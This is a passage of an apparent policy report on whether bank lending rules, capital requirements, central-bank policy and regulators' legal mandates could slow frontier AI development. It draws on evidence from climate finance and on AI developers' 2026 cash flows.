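A higher cost of capital might not help anyway. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavy polluters polluted significantly more when their financing became more expensive, while clean companies barely changed when theirs became cheaper. A likely reason is that expensive financing makes it more attractive to run an old furnace harder for immediate cash than to buy a cleaner one that pays off slowly.

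Hartzmark and Shue also criticise investors for rewarding percentage cuts in emissions. An insurer that emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year saves 5,000 tonnes by halving its emissions. A cement maker that emits 10 million tonnes saves 100,000 by cutting 1%, yet it looks worse on this measure.

### Banks that refuse to lend

Refusing a company a loan can hurt it more directly than selling its shares, because the company goes without new money unless another lender steps in. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) tested this on coal, which depends heavily on large loans and bonds that banks arrange. They collected 126 statements, published between 2014 and 2021, in which 82 banks limited their financing of coal, and scored each policy by the fraction of possible coal deals it would ban. Barclays' strictest policy scored 0.93, while the policy of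 the Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out little more than new coal power plants, scored 0.14.

Green and Vallee followed the borrowing of 486 coal companies from 2005 to 2021. Many of these companies might have wanted fewer loans anyway, because coal was declining in their countries. They therefore compared companies of similar size in the same country and year that had differed, before 2014, in how much they relied on banks that later adopted strict policies.

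A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure, a typical gap between companies, reduced a company's yearly debt issuance by about 20%. Small companies and mining companies lost the most. Green and Vallee found little sign that borrowers replaced the money by borrowing from other banks or selling shares. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, said in 2020 that its banks supported it well, but by 2023 he said outside funding was "increasingly difficult" to attract.

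After 2015, the same increase in exposure also made a coal-fired plant 41% more likely to close in any given year. If 2% of plants would normally close each year, 13 out of 100 would close within seven years, and the higher rate would raise this to 18.

The 2024 draft estimated that bank policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions. It left out emissions from whatever replaced the lost electricity, and Green and Vallee suggested halving the figure to allow for this. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatons. The world's coal plants emit roughly ten gigatons a year, so several years of bank policies prevented about three weeks' worth of those emissions. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the estimated effect on borrowing.

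*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) studies a vaguer promise, made by 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative between 2015 and 2018. The initiative asks companies to set emission targets consistent with the Paris climate agreement. The paper follows 2,216 companies around the world from 2013 to 2018 and compares those that had borrowed from one of these banks before 2013 with those that had not. It also compares how different banks treated the same company in the same quarter, so a fall in that company's demand for loans cannot explain the result.

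Heavy polluters lost credit. For each fifteenfold increase in a company's emissions, its bank debt fell by a further 10.4% and its total debt by 5.5%, relative to companies without ties to the 27 banks. The gap arose partly because cleaner companies received more credit. Investment fell by 4%.

The average company with ties to these banks did reduce its emissions, but heavy polluters cut theirs no more than other companies did, even after three years. The heavy polluters' environmental ratings improved, mostly because they showed more awareness of opportunities in clean technology. Kacperczyk and Peydró consider this a sign of greenwashing. The banks seem to have agreed, since they cut credit most sharply to heavy polluters that had made climate pledges.

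*Walking the Talk* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from surveys of 644 bank executives and 4,719 companies in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Companies that borrowed from banks with climate commitments were more likely to make green investments. This doesn't contradict the finding on emissions, because a company can buy solar panels and still emit as much as before.

Green and Vallee also discuss two failed American campaigns. One was a set of bank policies against mountaintop-removal mining, in which companies blast away hilltops to reach coal. The other was Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department pressed banks to drop businesses it considered prone to fraud, such as payday lenders.

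| Campaign | Banks involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal exit policies | Had provided 60% of coal companies' debt | Less borrowing and more plant closures |
| Science-based targets | Took part in about 80% of the loans studied | Less borrowing, but no extra fall in heavy polluters' emissions |
| Mountaintop-mining policies | Kept lending despite their own policies | No effect on borrowers |
| Operation Choke Point | A small group | Borrowers switched to other lenders |

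A campaign needs banks that keep their commitments, and enough of them that borrowers can't go elsewhere. That explains the two failures but not the difference between the two larger studies, since banks in both had a big share of the market. That difference probably depends more on the kind of business. A coal plant has no clean version, so an owner short of money can only use it less or close it, whereas a steelmaker can keep its old furnaces running and cancel the new ones. The heavy polluters that Kacperczyk and Peydró studied invested less without any extra cut in emissions, which fits what Hartzmark and Shue found. Kacperczyk and Peydró's study also ends in 2018, before many of the strictest coal policies took effect.

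When banks lend less to an industry, other lenders often supply the money instead. In *Banking on Carbon*, Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala (2024) studied cap-and-trade laws, which limit total emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. Banks gave heavy emitters shorter loans at higher rates, and lenders outside the banking system supplied a larger share of the money. Companies listed on a stock exchange were barely affected.

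Banks can also replace other sources of funding. *Too-big-to-strand* finds that fossil-fuel companies replaced bonds with loans from large banks as the risk from climate policy rose.

### Capital charges and central-bank purchases

Public authorities can impose rules on every bank at once. Finance Watch, a European campaign group, has proposed a risk weight of 150% for loans to existing fossil-fuel production and 1,250% for loans to new production. Others have proposed lower weights for green loans. At the funding costs used earlier for AI loans, a weight of 75% instead of 100% would make a green loan about 21 basis points cheaper, and a weight of 150% would make a fossil-fuel loan 42 basis points more expensive. A weight of 1,250% would stop banks from lending to new production, but oil companies could still sell bonds.

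Lower capital requirements for green loans also leave banks with less capital against borrowers that can still go bankrupt, as offshore wind developers' troubles in 2023 showed. That year the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for the EU's banks, advised against both lower requirements for green loans and higher ones for polluting loans, partly because capital requirements are meant to reflect the risk of loss. Hungary's central bank, however, has offered lower requirements for some green loans since 2020.

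Brazil tried the stricter approach in 2017, when it required large banks to consider environmental and social risks in assessing how much capital they needed. Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega (2024) found that these banks moved credit away from exposed industries, mainly by making fewer long-term loans to small companies. Smaller banks, which the rule exempted, lent more to the same industries.

The economists Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp, in *Green Capital Requirements*, argue that such rules can protect banks from climate losses but won't necessarily reduce emissions. They do see an indirect benefit, because a government may hesitate to tax carbon if the tax would bankrupt polluters and bring down their banks. Once the banks have enough capital to survive those losses, the government can tax carbon with less fear of a crisis. Similarly, a government might restrict AI training more readily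 if banks could survive the resulting defaults.

Central banks have tried the gentler method of favouring greener companies when they buy bonds. The European Central Bank (ECB) owned about €345 billion of corporate bonds, which it had bought to hold down interest rates. In October 2022 it began to favour companies with lower emissions, better climate targets and fuller disclosure when it replaced bonds that had matured. The carbon intensity of its purchases fell by about 65% within months. But in July 2023 the ECB stopped replacing most of its maturing bonds, so the policy then affected few purchases. The Bank of England adopted a similar policy in November 2021 and decided three months later to sell all its corporate bonds.

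Even a lasting tilt would have the same weakness as divestment, because other investors can buy the bonds that the central bank avoids. In a model by Alessandro Ferrari and Valerio Nispi Landi, green bond purchases reduce emissions only slightly, and only if investors don't treat green and dirty bonds as interchangeable.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The most ambitious voluntary effort was the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy, helped launch in April 2021. It had more than 140 members at its peak, according to Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to publish their progress, but they didn't have to stop lending to any industry. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite research that found little change in members' lending.

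American conservatives attacked the alliance as a cartel. Critics said banks were agreeing to restrict the fossil fuel market, which antitrust law forbids competitors to do. In November 2024 conservative state attorneys general sued the asset managers BlackRock and State Street, alleging that they had colluded against coal. The attorneys general cited the firms' membership of net-zero coalitions as evidence, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*. The banking alliance was not a defendant, but the suit gave banks a reason to fear that membership could get them sued.

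Donald Trump's election in November 2024 added political pressure on banks to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and the six largest American banks had left by early 2025. Canada's biggest banks left in January, and HSBC, UBS and Barclays followed in the summer. On 3 October 2025 the remaining 120 or so members voted to stop the alliance's work immediately and keep only its written guidance.

The world's 65 largest banks committed $906 billion to fossil-fuel companies in 2025, $65 billion more than the year before, according to a report by the Rainforest Action Network and other campaign groups, summarised in Truthdig's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surges as Big Banks Retreat From Climate Pledges*. Their financing of fossil-fuel expansion grew by 27%. Rising investment in pipelines and gas exports explains much of this growth, so the increase doesn't show how much the alliance had been restraining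 their financing.

Changes in the banks' own rules are better evidence of a retreat. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their bans on financing coal and Arctic drilling with case-by-case reviews, according to Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows*.

European banks have retreated less from their climate commitments. Grist's *Banks are financing the fossil fuel industry’s next growth strategy* reports that several have begun to reduce their fossil-fuel financing. Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* describes a London School of Economics assessment in which European banks scored highest, partly because EU law makes them disclose the emissions they finance. This legal duty seems to have outlasted many of the voluntary promises.

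American banks still face pressure over their remaining climate policies. A 2021 Texas law bars state bodies from investing in companies that "boycott" fossil fuels and requires many state contractors to promise not to. A federal judge struck the law down in February 2026 as too broad and too vague, according to Simpson Thacher (2026). Simpson Thacher later reported that an appeals court let Texas enforce it in May while the case continued.

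The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also examined nine large banks and found policies that restricted services to oil, coal and firearms companies, among others. On 18 November 2026 the conservative group Consumers' Research asked the agency to investigate JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley over their remaining climate commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Wall Street’s Climate Cartel Faces New Scrutiny Over “Blatant Weaponization”* (2026), a partisan account, reports the request.

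### Fossil fuels and AI as targets

Coal is close to an ideal target for a financial campaign, and most of the ways frontier AI differs from it make the task harder. A bank can check how much of a company's revenue comes from coal. Barclays, for example, set a limit of 50% for 2020, falling to 10% by 2030. No comparable figure exists for the danger of an AI model. Lenders could limit training compute, but larger models are not always more dangerous, and experts disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe at all. If heavy polluters can improve their environmental ratings without an extra cut in emissions, an AI developer could probably improve its safety rating just as easily, and outsiders would have no measure like tonnes of emissions to check the rating against.

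AI may be a better target for tight credit than polluting industries in one respect. A steelmaker often becomes cleaner by investing in new equipment, so higher financing costs can leave it dirtier. An AI developer invests in new equipment largely to build and run more capable models, which is the activity that worries safety campaigners. Scarcer funding should therefore limit that activity, unless the developer cuts its safety work instead.

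Coal was easier to leave because a utility can replace coal power with gas, wind or solar power, and its bank can finance the replacement. Clean energy now attracts twice as much capital as fossil fuels, according to an opinion article in American Banker. Many of frontier AI's customers could use older or smaller models, but those run on the same kinds of chip in the same data centres. A bank that kept financing the older or smaller models would struggle to avoid financing frontier models as well.

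There are few frontier AI developers, so lenders should find them easier to watch than fossil fuel companies and could track every important one by name. Green and Vallee started from a list of 935 coal companies, and the ten largest recipients of bank financing for fossil fuels received only 15.2% of it in 2025. But the coal policies affected small companies most, and several frontier developers belong to some of the richest companies in the world or rent computing power from them.

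Coal companies also depended on banks for both loans and bond sales, but AI builders get most of their debt from sources other than bank loans. Banks could affect more of that debt if they also refused to arrange bond sales, since even the $44 billion deal for SpaceX's chips used Goldman Sachs. Private-credit firms could still lend without banks.

Investors who sold AI shares would achieve little more than those who sold oil shares. Suppose AI companies made up 40% of the stock market and their shares had a correlation of only 0.8 with the rest. If investors with 2% of the money refused to own AI shares, the AI companies' cost of capital would rise by less than two basis points under the formula above.

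A campaign against AI would also have less time than the one against coal. Policies restricting coal finance took about seven years to spread to banks that had supplied most of the industry's debt. OpenAI reports that its computing power grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025.

Political support may be the biggest difference between climate finance and AI. The Paris Agreement gave banks a goal that almost every government had accepted, but the climate alliance still collapsed within nine months of Trump's return to office. No such treaty limits frontier AI, and in 2026 British and American regulators were planning to make bank lending easier.

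Banks that agreed not to fund frontier AI would invite the same accusation of collusion. If only one bank refused, developers could borrow from another, as businesses did during Operation Choke Point. A regulator could avoid both problems with a rule that applied to every bank, if it had the legal authority to make one for this purpose.

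## Whether regulators may use financial rules to slow AI

Legislatures gave financial regulators their powers to keep prices stable, banks sound and investors informed. Regulators can restrict AI lending, sometimes severely, when it threatens those goals. But none of the main American, British or euro-area authorities has clear power to restrict a financially sound loan on the grounds that the models it pays for might be dangerous.

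### The case against stretching a mandate

Suppose central bank officials become convinced that frontier AI could kill millions of people. Their legislature has debated and rejected a limit on training. The officials then raise the capital requirement on data-centre loans until few banks will make them. They have overridden elected politicians, and voters can't remove them for it. Their successors could use the same method against gun makers or oil companies. The public might also start to doubt the central bank's other unpopular decisions, such as raising interest rates.

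Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made a similar argument about climate change in a Stockholm speech, *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"* (2023). He said that legislatures should rarely make agencies independent, and only for narrow purposes, and that the Fed should "stick to our knitting". He thought elected politicians should make climate policy because it helps some companies and regions at the expense of others. He accepted that supervisors should check whether banks manage their financial risks from climate change, but thought it would be wrong to use interest rates or bank supervision to make the economy greener without a new law.

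Under Powell's distinction, a supervisor could ask how much a bank would lose if a neocloud defaulted, but not whether the neocloud's customers should be training such capable models.

### What the governing laws allow

A 1977 law requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. Other laws make it responsible for the safety and soundness of banks. It shares this job with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A 1983 law gives all three wide discretion over minimum capital. The OCC and FDIC have since narrowed another of their powers. From 2 November 2026, they can treat a practice as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from prudent banking and either has materially harmed the bank, is likely to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss, according to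 Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Defining "Unsafe or Unsound Practice"*.

Britain's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the part of the Bank of England that watches for risks to the whole financial system, has a broader mandate. Its first duty is to financial stability. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, as Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor (finance minister), restated in her *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*. But the Act that sets these duties does not authorise the FPC to do anything it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth.

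The EU treaty similarly requires the European Central Bank (ECB) to keep prices stable and, without compromising that, to support the EU's general economic policies. The ECB also supervises the largest euro-area banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require companies to publish information "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". When it writes rules, it must also consider their effects on efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise money.

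| Authority | What it could do on financial grounds | What it could not do on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Raise risk weights or toughen stress tests to match likely losses on AI loans | Penalise a sound loan because the borrower trains dangerous models |
| FPC | Recommend more capital for AI loans | Put slower AI ahead of financial stability |
| ECB | Make a bank hold more capital if it manages AI risks badly | Pursue a slowdown that the EU has not adopted as policy |
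| SEC | Require companies to disclose AI debts and material safety failures | Block a share sale because the company's product is dangerous |

The FPC can order higher capital requirements only for loans for housing or commercial property and loans to other financial companies. For AI loans, it would have to recommend a higher requirement to the bank supervisor, which could refuse if it explained why. The Treasury could add AI loans to the list with Parliament's approval.

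In 2025 the ECB made the Spanish bank Abanca pay €187,650 for being late to assess the financial risks it faced from climate change. The ECB could similarly penalise a bank that ignored an order to assess its exposure to AI borrowers, but the bank would be free to keep lending once it had done the assessment.

### Pressure without a rule

Regulators can also discourage lending informally, but Operation Choke Point shows the legal danger. In this campaign, which began in 2012, the Justice Department targeted businesses it considered prone to fraud. It used a list of "high-risk" types of merchant, including payday lenders, that FDIC staff had drawn up, according to Davis Polk's *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants* (2020). Many of the merchants were operating lawfully.

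Payday lenders sued the agencies over Operation Choke Point in 2014. In July 2017 a federal court let them pursue their claim that the agencies had denied them due process, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Settles Operation Choke Point Lawsuit* (2019). The Justice Department ended the operation the next month but maintained that it had uncovered crimes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017).

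The FDIC settled in May 2019. It admitted that some employees had acted against its policies in dealing with payday lenders, and it promised more training for examiners. The FDIC's *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* also sets out the procedure it had adopted in 2015. An examiner who wants a bank to close a customer's account must give the reasons in writing and get a regional director's approval. Damage to the bank's reputation is not a sufficient reason. Regional directors reported no recommendations to close accounts in the procedure's first four years. The OCC denied taking part in Operation Choke Point, according to My Compliance Resource's *Operation Choke Point Lawsuit Settled*.

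The case was settled, so no court ruled on whether the operation was lawful. Fighting fraud was clearly the Justice Department's job, and the dispute was mostly about its methods. A regulator with equally good reason to worry about AI would face the same objection if its examiners hinted that banks should drop AI borrowers, who would get no hearing and no written decision to challenge.

In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with the group because of its views. That ruling protects speech, so it would help an AI developer only if a regulator were punishing the developer for something it had said.

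President Trump went further in August 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). It cites Operation Choke Point and condemns "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes refusing a loan or offering worse terms because of political objections to a customer's lawful business. The order gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their manuals. According to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025), it covers more institutions than a fair-access rule that the OCC issued at the end of Trump's first term and the Biden administration shelved.

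A rule from the OCC and the FDIC (2026) that took effect in June 2026 made the policy harder to reverse. It bars them from taking action against banks to discourage, for political reasons, lawful business that agency staff disfavour. The forbidden actions include "any adjustment of the institution's capital requirement". In February, the Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule for itself, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026).

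An examiner who raised one bank's capital requirement because AI is unpopular would break the OCC and FDIC rule. A higher risk weight for AI loans at all banks, based on estimated losses, should comply with it. A risk weight meant to prevent a catastrophe is a less clear case, because the rule does not define "political reasons". Supporters of AI safety would call preventing mass deaths a public-safety reason, but an AI company would probably call it political. A later administration could repeal the rule, but it would first have to propose the change and consider public comments.

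The policy also affects banks that want to avoid AI on their own initiative. The OCC's October 2026 report on nine large banks criticised vague policies on controversial customers. But the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, accepted that banks need not serve everyone if they judge customers by objective measures of risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Final Report On Debanking Focuses On Subjective Risk Practices* (2026). Under that standard, a bank could turn down a neocloud because it had reached its lending limit for the industry, but not simply because its directors oppose frontier AI.

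### Climate rules that never took hold

The Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a climate network of central banks, in December 2020. It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, saying that the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's mandate. In October 2025, American bank regulators also withdrew their principles for how large banks should manage climate-related financial risks. Overseeing how banks manage those risks was the narrow role that Powell had defended in Stockholm. Staying within a mandate may be right in principle, but it doesn't protect a policy from a government that dislikes the subject.

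The SEC's climate rule had a similar fate. The SEC adopted it in March 2024 to make listed companies report climate risks and, in some cases, their greenhouse gas emissions. Republican attorneys general and business groups sued, arguing that the SEC lacked the authority, and the SEC put the rule on hold. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025 but later asked the court to decide the case anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* reports that the court refused and told the SEC to defend the rule or reconsider it.

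In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its 2024 climate disclosure rule, which never took effect (Ballotpedia, *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule*, 2026). It now argues that the rule falls outside the agency's core mission, would be expensive to follow and could discourage companies from listing their shares (DLA Piper, *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure*, 2026).

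No court decided whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule, so the dispute does little to clarify the law. It is more useful for judging how long such a rule might last. The proposal to rescind the rule came 26 months after its adoption. If an AI developer's computing power quadrupled every year, it would grow about twentyfold in 26 months. A rule on AI debts would be easier to defend than one on AI safety, because debts obviously matter to investors, but opponents could still delay it in court.

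### Guidance and major questions

Guidance is quicker to issue than a rule, but it has legal limits too. The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans, which pushed much of that lending out of banks, was supposed to be advice, but in October 2017 the GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send rules to Congress, which can cancel them by simple majorities in both houses if the president agrees, or by overriding a veto. The agency then can't issue substantially the same rule again unless a new law allows it.

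Congress never voted to cancel the leveraged-loan guidance. But regulators responded to the wider dispute by stressing that guidance does not bind banks, and the OCC and FDIC withdrew this guidance in December 2025. Guidance on AI lending would face the same difficulty, because it would have little effect if banks felt free to ignore it, but opponents could ask Congress to treat it as a rule and cancel it if banks felt obliged to follow it.

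A formal rule could still fail under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency did not have that authorisation when it tried to make power companies switch from coal to cleaner sources. A bank regulator that tried to move hundreds of billions of dollars away from AI would be making a similar choice about which industry should grow.

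The regulator could answer that Congress has clearly authorised it to set capital requirements, and that it has set them for decades. That is a good defence of a moderate risk weight based on expected losses. It is much weaker if the regulator sets the weight high enough to stop sound loans, because Congress authorised capital requirements to protect banks, not to control how fast AI advances.

### When AI threatens the banks themselves

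Supporters of using financial rules can reply that dangerous AI is already a financial risk. The Bank of England treats failures to control AI agents as a financial risk, and the Chancellor has asked the Financial Policy Committee by letter to regard cyber and operational risks as relevant to its main objective, according to Financial Institutions News.

This gives the FPC good grounds to act on AI, but lending restrictions are a poor way to deal with a cyber risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that an AI-assisted attack costs British finance £50 billion, the expected loss is £500 million a year. A 150% risk weight might shrink a data centre by about 2%. If it cut the expected loss by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, it would save £10 million a year. Better defences that halved the damage would save £250 million a year.

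Some risks are so large that better defences wouldn't help. Preventing human extinction from AI could count as protecting financial stability, since the banks would fail too, but the same reasoning would put central banks in charge of preventing nuclear war and pandemics. This would remove any limit on their mandate, and the objection is that the mandate needs limits.

### Directions from elected politicians

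The British and European duties to support government policy offer a better answer to the complaint about democracy. A Chancellor can tell the FPC in a public letter what the government's economic policy is. One such letter, HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, restored sustainable finance as a priority. Another Chancellor could ask the FPC to support slower growth in AI lending, and would answer to Parliament for the request.

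At the moment this duty weighs against slowing AI. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) asks the FPC to support growth and competitiveness, and the British government sees AI as a source of both. The EU treaty forbids the ECB to take instructions from governments, so it has to look to the EU's adopted policies instead. For climate, these include a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, but it does not limit the growth of AI, and the European Commission wants to help pay for very large AI data centres.

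A legislature could also explicitly give regulators this power. Congress did something similar in 2010 when it required mining companies to include safety records in their financial reports. The same law told the SEC to make companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The purpose was humanitarian, but Congress had clearly assigned the SEC the task. A federal appeals court still struck down part of the resulting rule because the way it made companies describe their products violated their freedom of speech. A similar law on AI safety would settle whether regulators had the authority to act, but it would still have to respect constitutional rights.

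The Credit Control Act of 1969 went much further, letting the president authorise the Fed to restrict any kind of credit to fight inflation. President Carter used it in March 1980, and the Fed made lenders place an interest-free deposit with it equal to 15% of any increase in certain consumer loans. Households cut their borrowing far more than officials had expected, and the economy shrank at an annual rate of about 8% that spring. A recession had already begun in January, so the controls caused only part of the fall. The Fed removed them by July, and the law expired in 1982.

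The best reply is for the legislature to grant regulators this power openly, which would remove the objection about authority and most of the objection about democracy. But a legislature willing to slow AI would have less need to act through banks. It could require a licence for the largest training runs, which would not make loans more expensive for data centres that store hospital records. Lenders could still help enforce such a law if they had to check that a borrower held a licence before releasing the money.

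### Real reasons and pretexts

Officials could also raise the cost of AI loans for safety reasons while citing only financial ones, but American courts can reject a rule justified this way. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's stated reason for it seemed contrived. But the Court also accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, and that these don't by themselves make a decision unlawful. So a regulator who fears AI can still write a valid rule on AI loans if the financial evidence supports it.

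One check is whether the size of the capital requirement matches the risk of loss. If 30% of AI borrowers defaulted in a severe slump and banks lost 40% of what they had lent them, the banks would lose 12% of their AI loans. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a risk weight of 150% would require capital equal to that loss. A weight of 1,250% would be justified only if banks could lose everything they had lent. Regulators should also treat other loans with the same risks the same way and lower the weight when the risks fall.

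These checks apply equally to regulators who want more AI. If officials gave AI loans an unusually low risk weight to help a national industry, they too would be using bank rules for industrial policy, and depositors would bear more of the risk.

### Interest rates

A central bank doesn't need new authority to raise interest rates if an AI boom raises inflation. Data-centre builders compete for electricians, equipment and power, which pushes up prices, and rising AI share prices encourage shareholders to spend more. AI investment also increases demand for capital, which the Bank of England thinks may be raising real interest rates around the world. AI could eventually lower inflation by making workers more productive, as Kevin Warsh argued before he became the Fed's chairman, but spending on data centres comes first.

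A central bank that raised rates to slow AI, rather than to fight inflation, would have to keep them high even after inflation returned to target, and accept unnecessary unemployment. That would violate the maximum-employment half of the Fed's mandate. In Britain, the Treasury defines price stability for the Bank of England at least once a year, according to its *Monetary policy remit* (2025), but the Bank must still put price stability first.

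Sweden's central bank tried something similar with household debt. It raised its rate from 0.25% to 2% between July 2010 and July 2011, partly because it feared households were borrowing too much. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor, objected that this would raise unemployment and do little about the debt. Inflation fell close to zero, against a target of 2%, and by October 2014 the bank had cut its rate to zero.

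Interest rates would be even harder to aim at AI, because frontier developers are a small part of the economy and several of the biggest builders have plenty of cash. If the rate on a ten-year loan rose from 7% to 10%, a developer with a fixed budget for repayments would build a data centre only an eighth smaller. The same three-point rise in mortgage rates, from 5% to 8%, would increase the monthly payment on a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years from about £1,170 to £1,540. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank of England already expects mortgage payments to rise for 6.5 million households over the next three years, typically by £100 a month.

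## Which AI developers depend on outside money

Even a lawful financial measure can slow a developer only if the developer, or a company it rents from, needs outside money. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which had more than $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026. Anthropic leases many of its chips from financing vehicles that borrowed to buy them. The same measure would therefore affect Anthropic much more than Google DeepMind.

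### Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. If it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings. Three of the four biggest builders had negative free cash flow in the quarter to September 2026.

| Company | Spending on buildings and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
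| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |

According to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion during the quarter. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on equipment, or $75.9 billion after equipment sales and incentives. By coincidence, Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of the same size, $42.4 billion, for the whole year to September, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

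ZeroHedge is a weak source, but Amazon's own releases support its figure of a $33.5 billion shortfall for the September quarter. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was −$7.6 billion in its July report and fell to −$42.4 billion a quarter later, so the September quarter was $34.8 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. That matches ZeroHedge's figure if Amazon had about $1.3 billion left over in the earlier quarter.

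Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, but its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a $5.2 billion payment towards a European Commission fine, which accounts for more than half of that shortfall. The figure for Meta's cash flow is from *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (TradingCenter.it, 2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the pressure on Meta's cash flow to legal settlements as well as AI.

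Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the quarter, more than four times its shortfall. Its savings alone could cover a shortfall of that size for seven years. A company's borrowing is therefore a poor measure of how much it needs lenders.

If these four companies had been unable to borrow or sell shares, and had not drawn on their savings, Amazon would have had to cut its spending by 44%, Alphabet by 18% and Meta by 6%. Microsoft would not have had to cut its spending. Together they would still have spent $163 billion in the quarter, 22% less than they did. At that rate, they would spend about $650 billion a year, far more than the $380 billion that the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

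The actual cut could be deeper, because the companies also need cash for dividends and maturing debts, and some of their income comes from AI developers that themselves depend on investors. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* notes that Amazon's cloud orders come from a wide mix of customers, which gives it some protection. Signed contracts would also slow any cut. Alphabet had more than $800 billion of purchase commitments and other obligations in July, according to Fortune (2026).

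Still, a company can stop needing lenders by spending less. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026. It had already spent about $172 billion by September, leaving about $48 billion for the last quarter. If its operations brought in the same amount as before, its shortfall would shrink from $33.5 billion to about $6 billion. The smaller shortfall may not last, because Hargreaves Lansdown expects Amazon's spending to rise again in 2027.

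Oracle expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next, and in October it pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of additional AI financing through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. This is the clearest sign so far of a hyperscaler limiting its plans while lenders grew wary, though Oracle might have slowed down anyway after finishing its current sites.

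Microsoft also spent less than planned, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Even if it had spent the full $50 billion it forecast, all in cash, it would have had about $14 billion left over. It expects positive cash flow for the full fiscal year ending in June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Analysts expect Alphabet's cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet still plans to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

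Bank rules would hardly affect these four companies, and higher bond borrowing costs would affect them only a little. Rules on selling shares are becoming slightly more relevant. Alphabet was planning a $40 billion share offering in July, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). From January 2027 Meta will have a new class of listed non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI, according to the share analysis *Meta-Aktie* (2026). Buyers will help fund Meta's models but won't be able to vote on safety proposals.

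### What OpenAI and Anthropic could afford from revenue

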